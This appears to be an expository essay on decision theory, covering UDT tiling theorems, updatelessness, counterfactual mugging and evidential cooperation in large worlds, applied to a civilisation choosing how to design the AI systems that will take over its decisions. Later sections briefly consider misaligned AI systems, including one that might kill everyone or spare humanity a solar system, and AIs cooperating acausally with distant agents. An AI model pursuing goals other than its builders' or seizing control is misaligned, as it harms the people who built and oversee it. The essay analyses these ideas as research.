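The proof for UDT 1.1 compares each policy that modifies the agent with one that only pretends to and then acts as the modified agent would have. Demski and colleagues assume *policy fairness*, meaning that two policies with the same effective behaviour have the same expected utility. Every policy that modifies the agent therefore has an equally good alternative that doesn't, so a UDT 1.1 agent never strictly prefers to modify itself.

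They don't find this result very satisfying, because a UDT 1.1 agent settles everything in one calculation and so has no later decision to trust. They want a theorem that respects the *Vingean principle* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013), which requires a tiling result to allow for an agent that can't predict what its successor will do. Monday's Alice is in this position whenever her program will act on calculations too long for her to do.

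For UDT 1.0, Demski and colleagues add an assumption that rules out traps like the red button. The assumption is that if a policy is at least as good overall as the agent's own, each of its actions, considered separately, also looks at least as good as the agent's own action. Under this assumption and policy fairness, UDT 1.0 never strictly prefers to modify itself either. But they point out that the agent's trust comes almost directly from an assumption that its decisions are good.

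A further theorem gives the agent a better reason for trust. The agent doesn't need to know what it will do later, only that its action will be whatever UDT 1.0 recommends. This result needs five assumptions:

- Each self-modification fixes exactly one other action, and that action can't be a further self-modification.
- Forcing an action is worth as much as pretending to force it and taking it anyway.
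- The agent is certain that it follows UDT 1.0.
- The agent is certain that the action it will choose separately is also part of the best combination of choices.
- The agent expects the best later action, whatever it turns out to be, to be worth at least as much as any specific action it could name now.

Demski and colleagues compare the last assumption to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is. They admit that the assumption comes close to violating the Vingean principle. The theorem also requires an agent that can assign probabilities to statements about those same probabilities, which is difficult to do without contradiction.

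None of these theorems covers an ordinary EDT agent, which updates on its observations and may want to restrict its own future choices. Demski and colleagues give the example of a threat to retaliate. An EDT agent may want others to believe the threat, but once the threat has failed, the agent won't retaliate if doing so would leave it worse off.

In their framework, an updateless agent can have correlated partners, because its prior can include beliefs about those partners. But the fairness assumptions can fail for such an agent, as with Finnveden's Alice and her defector. The theorems apply only if the parent's choice and the successor's choice are equally good evidence about the partners, in which case it doesn't matter whose correlations the successor uses.

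The theorems also don't yet cover an agent with limited computing power. Demski and colleagues expect a realistic version to build on logical inductors. But an inductor's early probabilities can be almost anything, so an agent that stuck to them could behave absurdly.

A variant of counterfactual mugging shows how they hope to limit the damage. Omega uses a biased coin, and Alice initially considers every possible bias equally likely. She sees some practice tosses before the real one. If the real toss lands heads, Omega asks her for $10. If it lands tails, Omega gives her $100, provided she would have paid on heads. What "would have paid" means depends on the version:

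- In one version, Omega considers only what she would have done after the practice tosses she actually saw. She should then use them to estimate the bias, and pay if the chance of heads is below 10/11. Ten practice heads in a row put it at 11/12, so she refuses.
- In the other version, Omega averages over every sequence of practice tosses she might have seen. Her payment after ten heads then adds to her expected reward in all the other cases too, so she pays.

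In the first version, an updateless agent behaves just like one that learns from the practice tosses, because its response to one sequence doesn't affect what it gets after another. Demski and colleagues want an updateless agent to behave as if it learns from calculations too. An agent with bad early beliefs could then learn from its later ones unless it had a specific reason not to. They don't yet know how to do this, partly because it is unclear what counts as an observation when an agent is only thinking.

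### Gains for the agent and gains for its other possible selves

An agent can sometimes benefit from ignoring what it knows without sacrificing anything. *Two Types of Updatelessness* distinguishes *all-upside* cases, in which the gains go to the agent that makes the decision, from *mixed-upside* cases, in which they go to other versions of it that might have existed.

One example of an all-upside case is a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent has far more computing power than the predictor. The agent can find out what is in the closed box by simulating the predictor. If it does so before deciding, it takes both boxes, since its choice is no longer evidence about their contents. The predictor can foresee this without fully simulating the agent, so it leaves the closed box empty. An agent that decides without using the simulation can take only the closed box and get the million.

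Counterfactual mugging is a mixed-upside case. The agent that pays gets nothing in return, and whether the policy was worthwhile depends on the prior. The post suggests separate methods for all-upside cases, which might allow firm guarantees, and mixed-upside cases, which would require compromise.

One commenter replied that in both cases the gains go to a different possible self. An agent that has simulated the predictor and seen an empty box won't get the million by taking that box alone. Its choice matters because it can make the situation it seems to be in impossible. In counterfactual mugging, by contrast, the agent exists whether or not it pays. The post's author accepted this and restated the distinction in terms of commitments. In an all-upside case, the agent's commitment rules out some possibilities and is definitely an improvement, but in a mixed-upside case it is a gamble.

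Another objection was that the distinction can't matter for long, because any AI that can rewrite itself will soon become fully updateless. For example, an agent that expects to face counterfactual mugging tomorrow should accept an offer to become an agent that pays. The author answered that full updatelessness may be impossible for an agent that is uncertain about mathematics. Such an agent must be ignorant enough to pay Omega, but know enough to understand the game and not act at random.

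The objector then modelled the game with an agent that searches for proofs. The agent can find only short proofs, the predictor can find medium ones, and it takes a long proof to determine the digit. The agent pays, but for a poor reason. It can't rule out that the digit has a shorter proof, in which case the predictor might reward every agent, whatever that agent would have done, so it can't work out what would happen if it refused.

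The author thought that an agent using probabilities could learn from experience that such digits are hard to compute. The objector replied that, if so, the agent could spend a short, fixed time choosing a successor program and then run it. This repeats the earlier construction. Someone pointed out that the agent's early beliefs might lead it to choose a bad successor.

Whether Alice should pay also depends on how Omega selects its questions. If Omega searches for complicated false statements and promises rewards if they are true, it will never have to pay out. Alice should choose a program that refuses such an Omega, even if she can't tell whether any particular statement is true. If Omega selects true and false statements equally often, she may do well on average by paying, even when she can easily see that a statement is false.

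### Keeping the same prior for ever

Soto argues that a completely stable agent must choose its whole policy using its current prior and never revise that policy. If Alice lets new information change how she evaluates policies, there may be an earlier moment when she would have given something up to prevent the change. But if she never revises her policy, she can't correct the mistakes she made on Monday.

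One critic replied that an updateless agent doesn't need to avoid learning, because it can learn anything and then respond as its earlier self would have wanted. Another thought that updateless agents should do at least as well as updating agents, since they can adopt a policy of ordinary updating wherever that looks best.

These replies are right about the digit of π, which Alice's program can use in a bet and disregard in Omega's game. Soto accepts that an agent could plan this way if it knew which situations it would face, but he thinks agents usually don't know this.

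The replies help less in the game of chicken. If Alice commits because she thinks Bob has a 5% chance of committing, and the chance is really 50%, her expected payoff is −$3.50, compared with $1.50 if she waits. She can't protect herself by choosing a program that first checks what Bob has done, because a program that checks and then backs down is waiting. She therefore has to use her Monday estimate to decide whether the program should check at all.

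Soto also considers a more ambitious solution, in which an agent learns everything and then decides which information to use. If that decision depends on what the agent has learned, others can exploit the agent as before. If it doesn't, the agent is following a fixed policy after all.

Between these extremes, an agent can ignore some kinds of information and update on others. One proposal keeps a small agent in charge of a large one's policy but lets the small agent learn too, much more slowly. The large agent would pay Omega only as long as the small one recommended it. This limits the harm from bad early beliefs, but it isn't fully stable, because the small agent might want to prevent itself from changing its mind later.

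Soto wrote his post in response to people who expected superintelligent AI systems to avoid bargaining problems by being updateless. He puts the chance that most such systems would converge on the same degree of updatelessness below 50%. Whether an agent benefits from ignoring a piece of information depends on how other agents will respond, and those agents may start from different priors.

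## A civilisation that hands its decisions to AI systems

A civilisation that builds AI systems to make its important decisions is a parent agent choosing its successor. Some writers on acausal cooperation think that how these systems will reason is one of the most important practical questions in their subject. They think so because of evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL), the proposal to promote the values of distant agents who reason similarly to us. If ECL is sound, the choice of successor affects what we and those agents can expect from each other.

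### Why help agents we will never meet?

Oesterheld starts by adapting a game from the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. Twenty people receive the same letter and must reply without communicating. Answering C adds $2 to every other player's payoff, while answering D adds $5 to the player's own. Each player gets $5 if all answer D and $38 if all answer C. Answering D earns a player $5 more whatever the others do, but the players also read in the letter that they think alike about strange problems such as this one.

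If a player's choice has an influence of *d* on each of the other 19, the advantage of C over D is 19 × $2 × *d* − $5. C is therefore better when *d* is above about 0.13. With only one other player, C would always be worse than D at these payoffs, however similar the two players were.

ECL applies this reasoning to the whole universe:

- The universe is probably so large that we can't affect or observe most of it, and it contains many other agents.
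- Some of those agents think about problems like this one as we do, so our choices are evidence about theirs.
- Their values differ from ours, and we can sometimes promote their values at little cost to our own, as they can for us.
- If we take such opportunities, this is evidence that they do too, which promotes our values in places we can't reach.

In Oesterheld's example, someone cares only about reducing suffering but lives in a world with little suffering left. They can add either 1 unit to what they value or 100 units to what distant agents value, such as art, science and happy lives. Elsewhere, someone who cares about art and interesting things already has plenty of both, and could easily relieve a great deal of suffering. If the two reason alike, each one's decision to help is evidence that the other helps.

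This works only for values about what happens far away. *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds*, an FAQ by supporters of the idea, points out that we can help distant agents who want less suffering anywhere, but not those who just want to eat ice cream themselves. As in the circle of three agents, the agents we help needn't be the ones who help us.

### What matters is relative influence

Our influence on any one distant agent may be tiny. The FAQ addresses this with a comparison from Oesterheld. If a box holds a million balls and each has an independent one in a thousand chance of being blue, the box almost certainly contains many blue balls. Similarly, if we have a small chance of influencing each of very many agents, we are likely to influence a large number of them. This argument fails if the chances are correlated in such a way that we probably influence nobody.

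Large numbers don't settle whether we should help, however, because some distant agents share our values. If we decide to help outsiders, this is evidence that those agents do the same instead of working for the values we share. Suppose equally many civilisations hold values V and W, and each can produce either 1 unit of what it values or *g* units of what the others value. For a V civilisation, let *r* be its influence on a W civilisation divided by its influence on another V civilisation. It should help when:

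r × g > 1

In Oesterheld's example, *g* is 100, so helping is worthwhile if *r* is above 1%. Adding more civilisations of both kinds increases the gains and losses equally, so the threshold stays the same.

Finnveden, in *Implications of ECL*, guesses that his decisions are at least 10% as much evidence about people with other values as about people who share his. He infers that he should care at least 10% as much about their values as about his own. Oesterheld's estimate for the FAQ is that acting on ECL is about as valuable to him as multiplying the resources of agents like him who share his values by 1.5 to 5.

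### Advice about descendants

We currently know little about what distant agents value and can do little for them. Oesterheld expects our descendants to be smarter and better at finding out how to help, so he advises us to make sure that they cooperate with these agents. He says the most important step may be to ensure that future superintelligent AI systems reason correctly about decision theory. Finnveden adds that future decision-makers will choose directly what to do with the universe.

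The FAQ treats this as a cooperative act in its own right, though it may look like postponing cooperation. A civilisation that genuinely tries to build cooperative AI joins a group of civilisations that do the same. All of them benefit from the ones that succeed, even though some will fail. The effort has to be genuine, because a half-hearted attempt is evidence that others are making half-hearted attempts too.

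It also helps with a difficulty that doesn't arise in the simple games. Distant civilisations have different options from ours, so it is unclear which of their choices correspond to which of ours. The FAQ proposes that many agents could recognise one general choice, which is to commit to doing their best, from then on, for the combined values of everyone they cooperate with. It mentions unpublished work arguing that differences in options make ECL irrelevant, but its best guess is that they don't.

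One commenter doubted that people can make this commitment. Suppose someone intends to help a broad range of values, and later has an opportunity to do so that would require a sacrifice. They will know by then that they aren't simply maximising those combined values. Their decision to help may therefore be evidence about others in the same concrete situation, but not about whether people like their earlier self really committed. People could try to change their own values, for instance by living among those who hold different ones, but the commenter would be wary of irreversible changes based on such an uncertain argument. Also, the more specific the method someone chooses, the fewer distant agents face a matching choice.

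A civilisation that designs its successor is better placed to commit than an individual, because it can write the commitment into the successor's program. It still has the problem of specificity, so a general instruction to cooperate should be better evidence about what others will do than an elaborate design of its own.

### What should the founders build?

Suppose a civilisation's founders follow EDT and are designing an AI system that will share their values and take over their decisions. They can build either of two successors:

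- a *bound* successor, which helps the agents who were correlated with the founders when they built it
- an *unbound* successor, which follows EDT itself and so helps the agents correlated with it

The founders probably have most in common with other evolved species that are about to build AI, while their successor may have more in common with distant AI systems. Some of those systems will be misaligned, with values very different from those their builders intended. Finnveden thinks our decisions are less likely to be evidence about misaligned AI systems than about evolved aliens, because the AI systems' minds and circumstances probably differ more from ours.

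To compare the successors, suppose each can turn 1 unit of resources into 5 units of what an outside group values. The founders' relative influence, *r*, is 0.4 for other evolved civilisations and 0 for distant misaligned AI systems. For the successor these figures are reversed. The outsiders are in a matching position, and each design would spend 10 units on helping:

| | Whom it helps | Cost | What the founders expect in return | Net value to the founders |
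|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bound successor | evolved civilisations | 10 | 0.4 × 50 = 20 | +10 |
| Unbound successor | misaligned AI systems | 10 | 0 | −10 |
| Successor that helps nobody | nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The unbound successor also calculates that it gains 10 units by helping. But the founders' decision to build it is no evidence about what distant misaligned systems do, so the founders count its help as a loss. Finnveden's argument that an EDT parent wants its successor to use the parent's correlations is still a conjecture, but if it is right, the founders should build the bound successor.

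The two designs might not differ much in practice. As Finnveden notes, an aligned AI system has the values of the species that built it, so helping it is the same as helping that species. If the AI systems correlated with the unbound successor are mostly aligned with species like the founders, both successors will promote the same values. The founders lose only when the unbound successor helps agents with values that no one correlated with the founders holds.

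Oesterheld's advice that descendants should cooperate is compatible with binding a successor to act on the founders' correlations rather than its own. The successor still needs to be intelligent, because it must find out which civilisations were correlated with the founders, what those civilisations value and how to help them. Finnveden also wants an EDT parent's successor to investigate these correlations. The founders can therefore leave the investigation to their successor.

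The advice to make AI systems reason correctly about decision theory is less clearly compatible. If correct reasoning means following EDT with one's own current beliefs, following this advice produces an unbound successor. Oesterheld has separate sections on giving an AI values inspired by ECL, which seems closer to binding the successor, and on getting it to arrive at cooperation on its own, which seems closer to leaving it unbound.

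He also recommends that all agents with the same decision algorithm maximise one weighted sum of everyone's values. If the founders and their successor agree on whom to include and how much weight to give each, it doesn't matter whose correlations the successor uses. The conflict arises when the successor's algorithm differs enough from the founders' to give it different partners.

Finnveden's argument also assumes that distant agents don't predict the founders' choice. But superintelligent systems might simulate civilisations and reward those that build certain kinds of AI. The founders would then have to consider how others would respond to each design, as Alice did when Bob's successor could read her machine's program. They might want an unbound successor if distant AI systems would reward them for building it. The FAQ generally treats such arrangements as acausal trade, in which one agent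 helps on condition that another does, and distinguishes them from ECL.

### If the founders cannot control the successor's values

Founders who fail to align their AI can't create a bound successor, but they may still prefer a misaligned AI that cooperates on the basis of its own correlations to one that never cooperates. Finnveden suggests that a misaligned AI sympathetic to ECL might leave humanity a solar system instead of killing everyone, but only if some distant agents cared enough about the survival of civilisations like ours. Such an AI might also trade with distant civilisations or avoid conflict with them.

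In the example, the founders lose 10 units when an aligned but unbound successor spends them on outsiders. They lose nothing when a misaligned AI does the same, because it would otherwise have spent the units on its own goals. If some of that help reaches civilisations correlated with the founders, the founders have a reason to welcome it.

The FAQ therefore recommends trying to ensure that powerful AI systems cooperate whether or not they are aligned, but says that this work might reduce the chance of aligning them. Finnveden finds it very hard to tell which changes to a misaligned AI's values would do more good than harm.

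### What to decide now

Finnveden would leave most questions about what humanity should eventually do to the future, and looks for irreversible mistakes that we could make soon. People might commit unwisely because they think they are in a race to commit. They might also learn too much too early, since he knows of no formal decision theory under which learning can't do harm. He suggests that developers might do well to keep early AI systems away from such questions until both people and AI systems can handle them better.

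He hopes careful thought will reduce these risks but recognises that careless thought could increase them. ECL might itself discourage hasty commitments, because they risk leaving everyone worse off and an agent that wants others to cooperate has a reason to avoid them.

The FAQ similarly recommends deferring the details of whom to help, and acting for now in ways that benefit a broad range of values. It makes an exception for getting AI systems to cooperate at all, because the opportunity may not last. We might lose control of an AI, the people in charge of it might not want it to consider ECL, or an aligned AI might make serious errors when it first does so. This is a reason to act soon only if future people and AI systems wouldn't reach the same conclusions anyway. The FAQ adds that we might need to make some commitments early, since our acausal influence may decrease over time.

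In a comment below it, Chi Nguyen, a co-author, raises a version of this worry about the AI systems themselves. An AI might reduce its influence on other agents before it discovers ECL. One precaution would be to make it aware of the danger early. Nguyen also allows that there may be no hurry, either because correlation or updatelessness may not work that way or because the loss may be negligible.

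Finnveden's argument supports the view that there is no hurry, but only for a bound successor. Suppose an unbound AI's relative influence on its partners falls from 0.4 to 0.1. Each unit it spends then returns only 5 × 0.1 = 0.5 units, so it stops helping. A bound AI that changes just as much keeps helping the founders' partners, because only the founders' influence at the handover counts. Founders who plan to build a bound successor should therefore worry about their own correlations before the handover. If they first learned in detail what distant civilisations had decided, they would have little influence left for their successor to use.

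Nguyen's precaution seems to conflict with Finnveden's suggestion of keeping early AI systems away from the subject. Developers could perhaps follow both by telling an AI to avoid certain investigations without asking it to work out the theory behind the instruction. Another commenter preferred to make AI systems philosophically competent and let them solve decision theory before they make any highly consequential decision. Nguyen largely agreed, but worried that accidents of training might influence which theory an AI adopts, and proposed studying how its views change under different conditions. Solving decision theory first is also risky for an unbound AI, because its conclusions could change which agents it resembles.

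Nguyen also wonders whether a civilisation must commit before it knows whether it will succeed in aligning its AI. If our civilisation succeeds and another fails, we could devote some of our resources to the other's values. This resembles the bargain Alice and Bob made before knowing which of them would have power. That bargain collapsed once they knew, because Bob then had nothing to offer.

In a large universe, a V civilisation may still have a reason to help W values after it learns that its own AI is aligned. Suppose some civilisations of each kind succeed in aligning their AI and others fail. If a successful V civilisation helps W values, this can be evidence that successful W civilisations help V values, and the V civilisation cares about V values everywhere. This requires that success hasn't made it too different from successful W civilisations, and that V and W are in similar bargaining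 positions. If W civilisations almost never succeed, they have little to offer in return, and a V civilisation would have to commit to helping them before it learned this.

### Agents who correlate with their own kind

The founders gain from helping outsiders only if they have enough influence on agents with other values. In *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, DiGiovanni (2025) doubts that ECL should change what humans or early AI systems do, and thinks this doubt probably applies to advanced superintelligences too. He sketches a model of decision-making in which agents are plausibly much more correlated with those who share their values than with those who don't.

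If he is right, *r* is small and *g* must be correspondingly large:

| Relative influence on agents with other values | Units they must gain for each unit given up |
|---|---|
| 40% | more than 2.5 |
| 10% | more than 10 |
| 1% | more than 100 |
| 0.1% | more than 1,000 |

At 0.1%, even Oesterheld's opportunity to produce 100 units for others by giving up 1 isn't worth taking. A larger universe doesn't make the argument work, because it also contains more agents who share our values.

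Nobody appears to have published a direct reply, but Finnveden had already considered the question from both sides. The argument for ECL looks much the same whatever one's values, so one person's response to it should be roughly equally good evidence about other people, whatever their values. He points to two groups concerned with the long-term future, one aiming mainly to create good things and the other to prevent suffering. Members of both have thought about ECL in similar ways.

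On the other hand, someone can learn most of how people in general respond to ECL by observing others. Their own decision may then be evidence mainly about agents who are especially like them, and shared values may be an important part of that likeness. Finnveden's estimate of at least 10% reflects his uncertainty.

Values should make little difference if the decision to cooperate mainly shows how agents respond to an abstract argument, but they could make a great deal of difference if it mainly shows what agents with a particular background and set of motives do. A few humans with different values reach similar conclusions, which is some evidence for Finnveden's side. But they share a species, a culture and often the same reading, so their agreement is weaker evidence about aliens or AI systems.

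*Why I think ECL shouldn't make you update your cause prio*, a forum post, accepts ECL in theory but also denies that it should change what people do. For it to do so, people would need:

- counterparts whose decisions match theirs but whose values differ
- a way to find out what those values are
- a way to find out how common each set of values is among the counterparts
- knowledge of what actions to take as a result

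The writer drafted it in 2023. In the published version, he says that it doesn't necessarily reflect his current views and that an earlier piece by DiGiovanni makes the same case better.

Oesterheld's advice addresses most of this list, because smarter descendants could learn what distant agents value, how common those values are and how to promote them. But if the founders have no counterparts with different values, a bound successor can't create any, however intelligent it is. Leaving the work to descendants is therefore a weaker answer to DiGiovanni's objection.

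Its effect on the founders' choice depends on whether it applies to them, to their successor or to both. In the earlier example, suppose *r* is either 0.4 or 0.01, where the founders' figure is for evolved civilisations and the successor's is for distant misaligned AI systems:

| Founders' *r* | Successor's *r* | Value of a bound successor to the founders | Value of an unbound successor to the founders |
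|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.4 | +10 | −10 |
| 0.4 | 0.01 | +10 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.4 | 0 | −10 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |

If DiGiovanni is right about humans but not about the successor, a bound successor would have few outsiders to help and would spend nearly everything on the founders' own values. The founders would still have a reason to bind it, because an unbound successor would spend resources on its own partners. If he is right about both, neither a bound nor an unbound successor would help outsiders unless doing so took very few resources, and the choice between them would hardly matter.

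The founders don't have to settle this before they build. Suppose they think *r* is equally likely to be 0.4 or 0.01, and that the same value holds for the civilisations they might help. A successor that always spent 10 units on those civilisations would have an expected value of 0.205 × 50 − 10 = 0.25 units. A successor that first found out which value was correct, and helped only if it was 0.4, would have an expected value of 5 units, minus the resources used to find out. As in the case with the buttons, the successor would have to ignore the founders' choice when it investigated.
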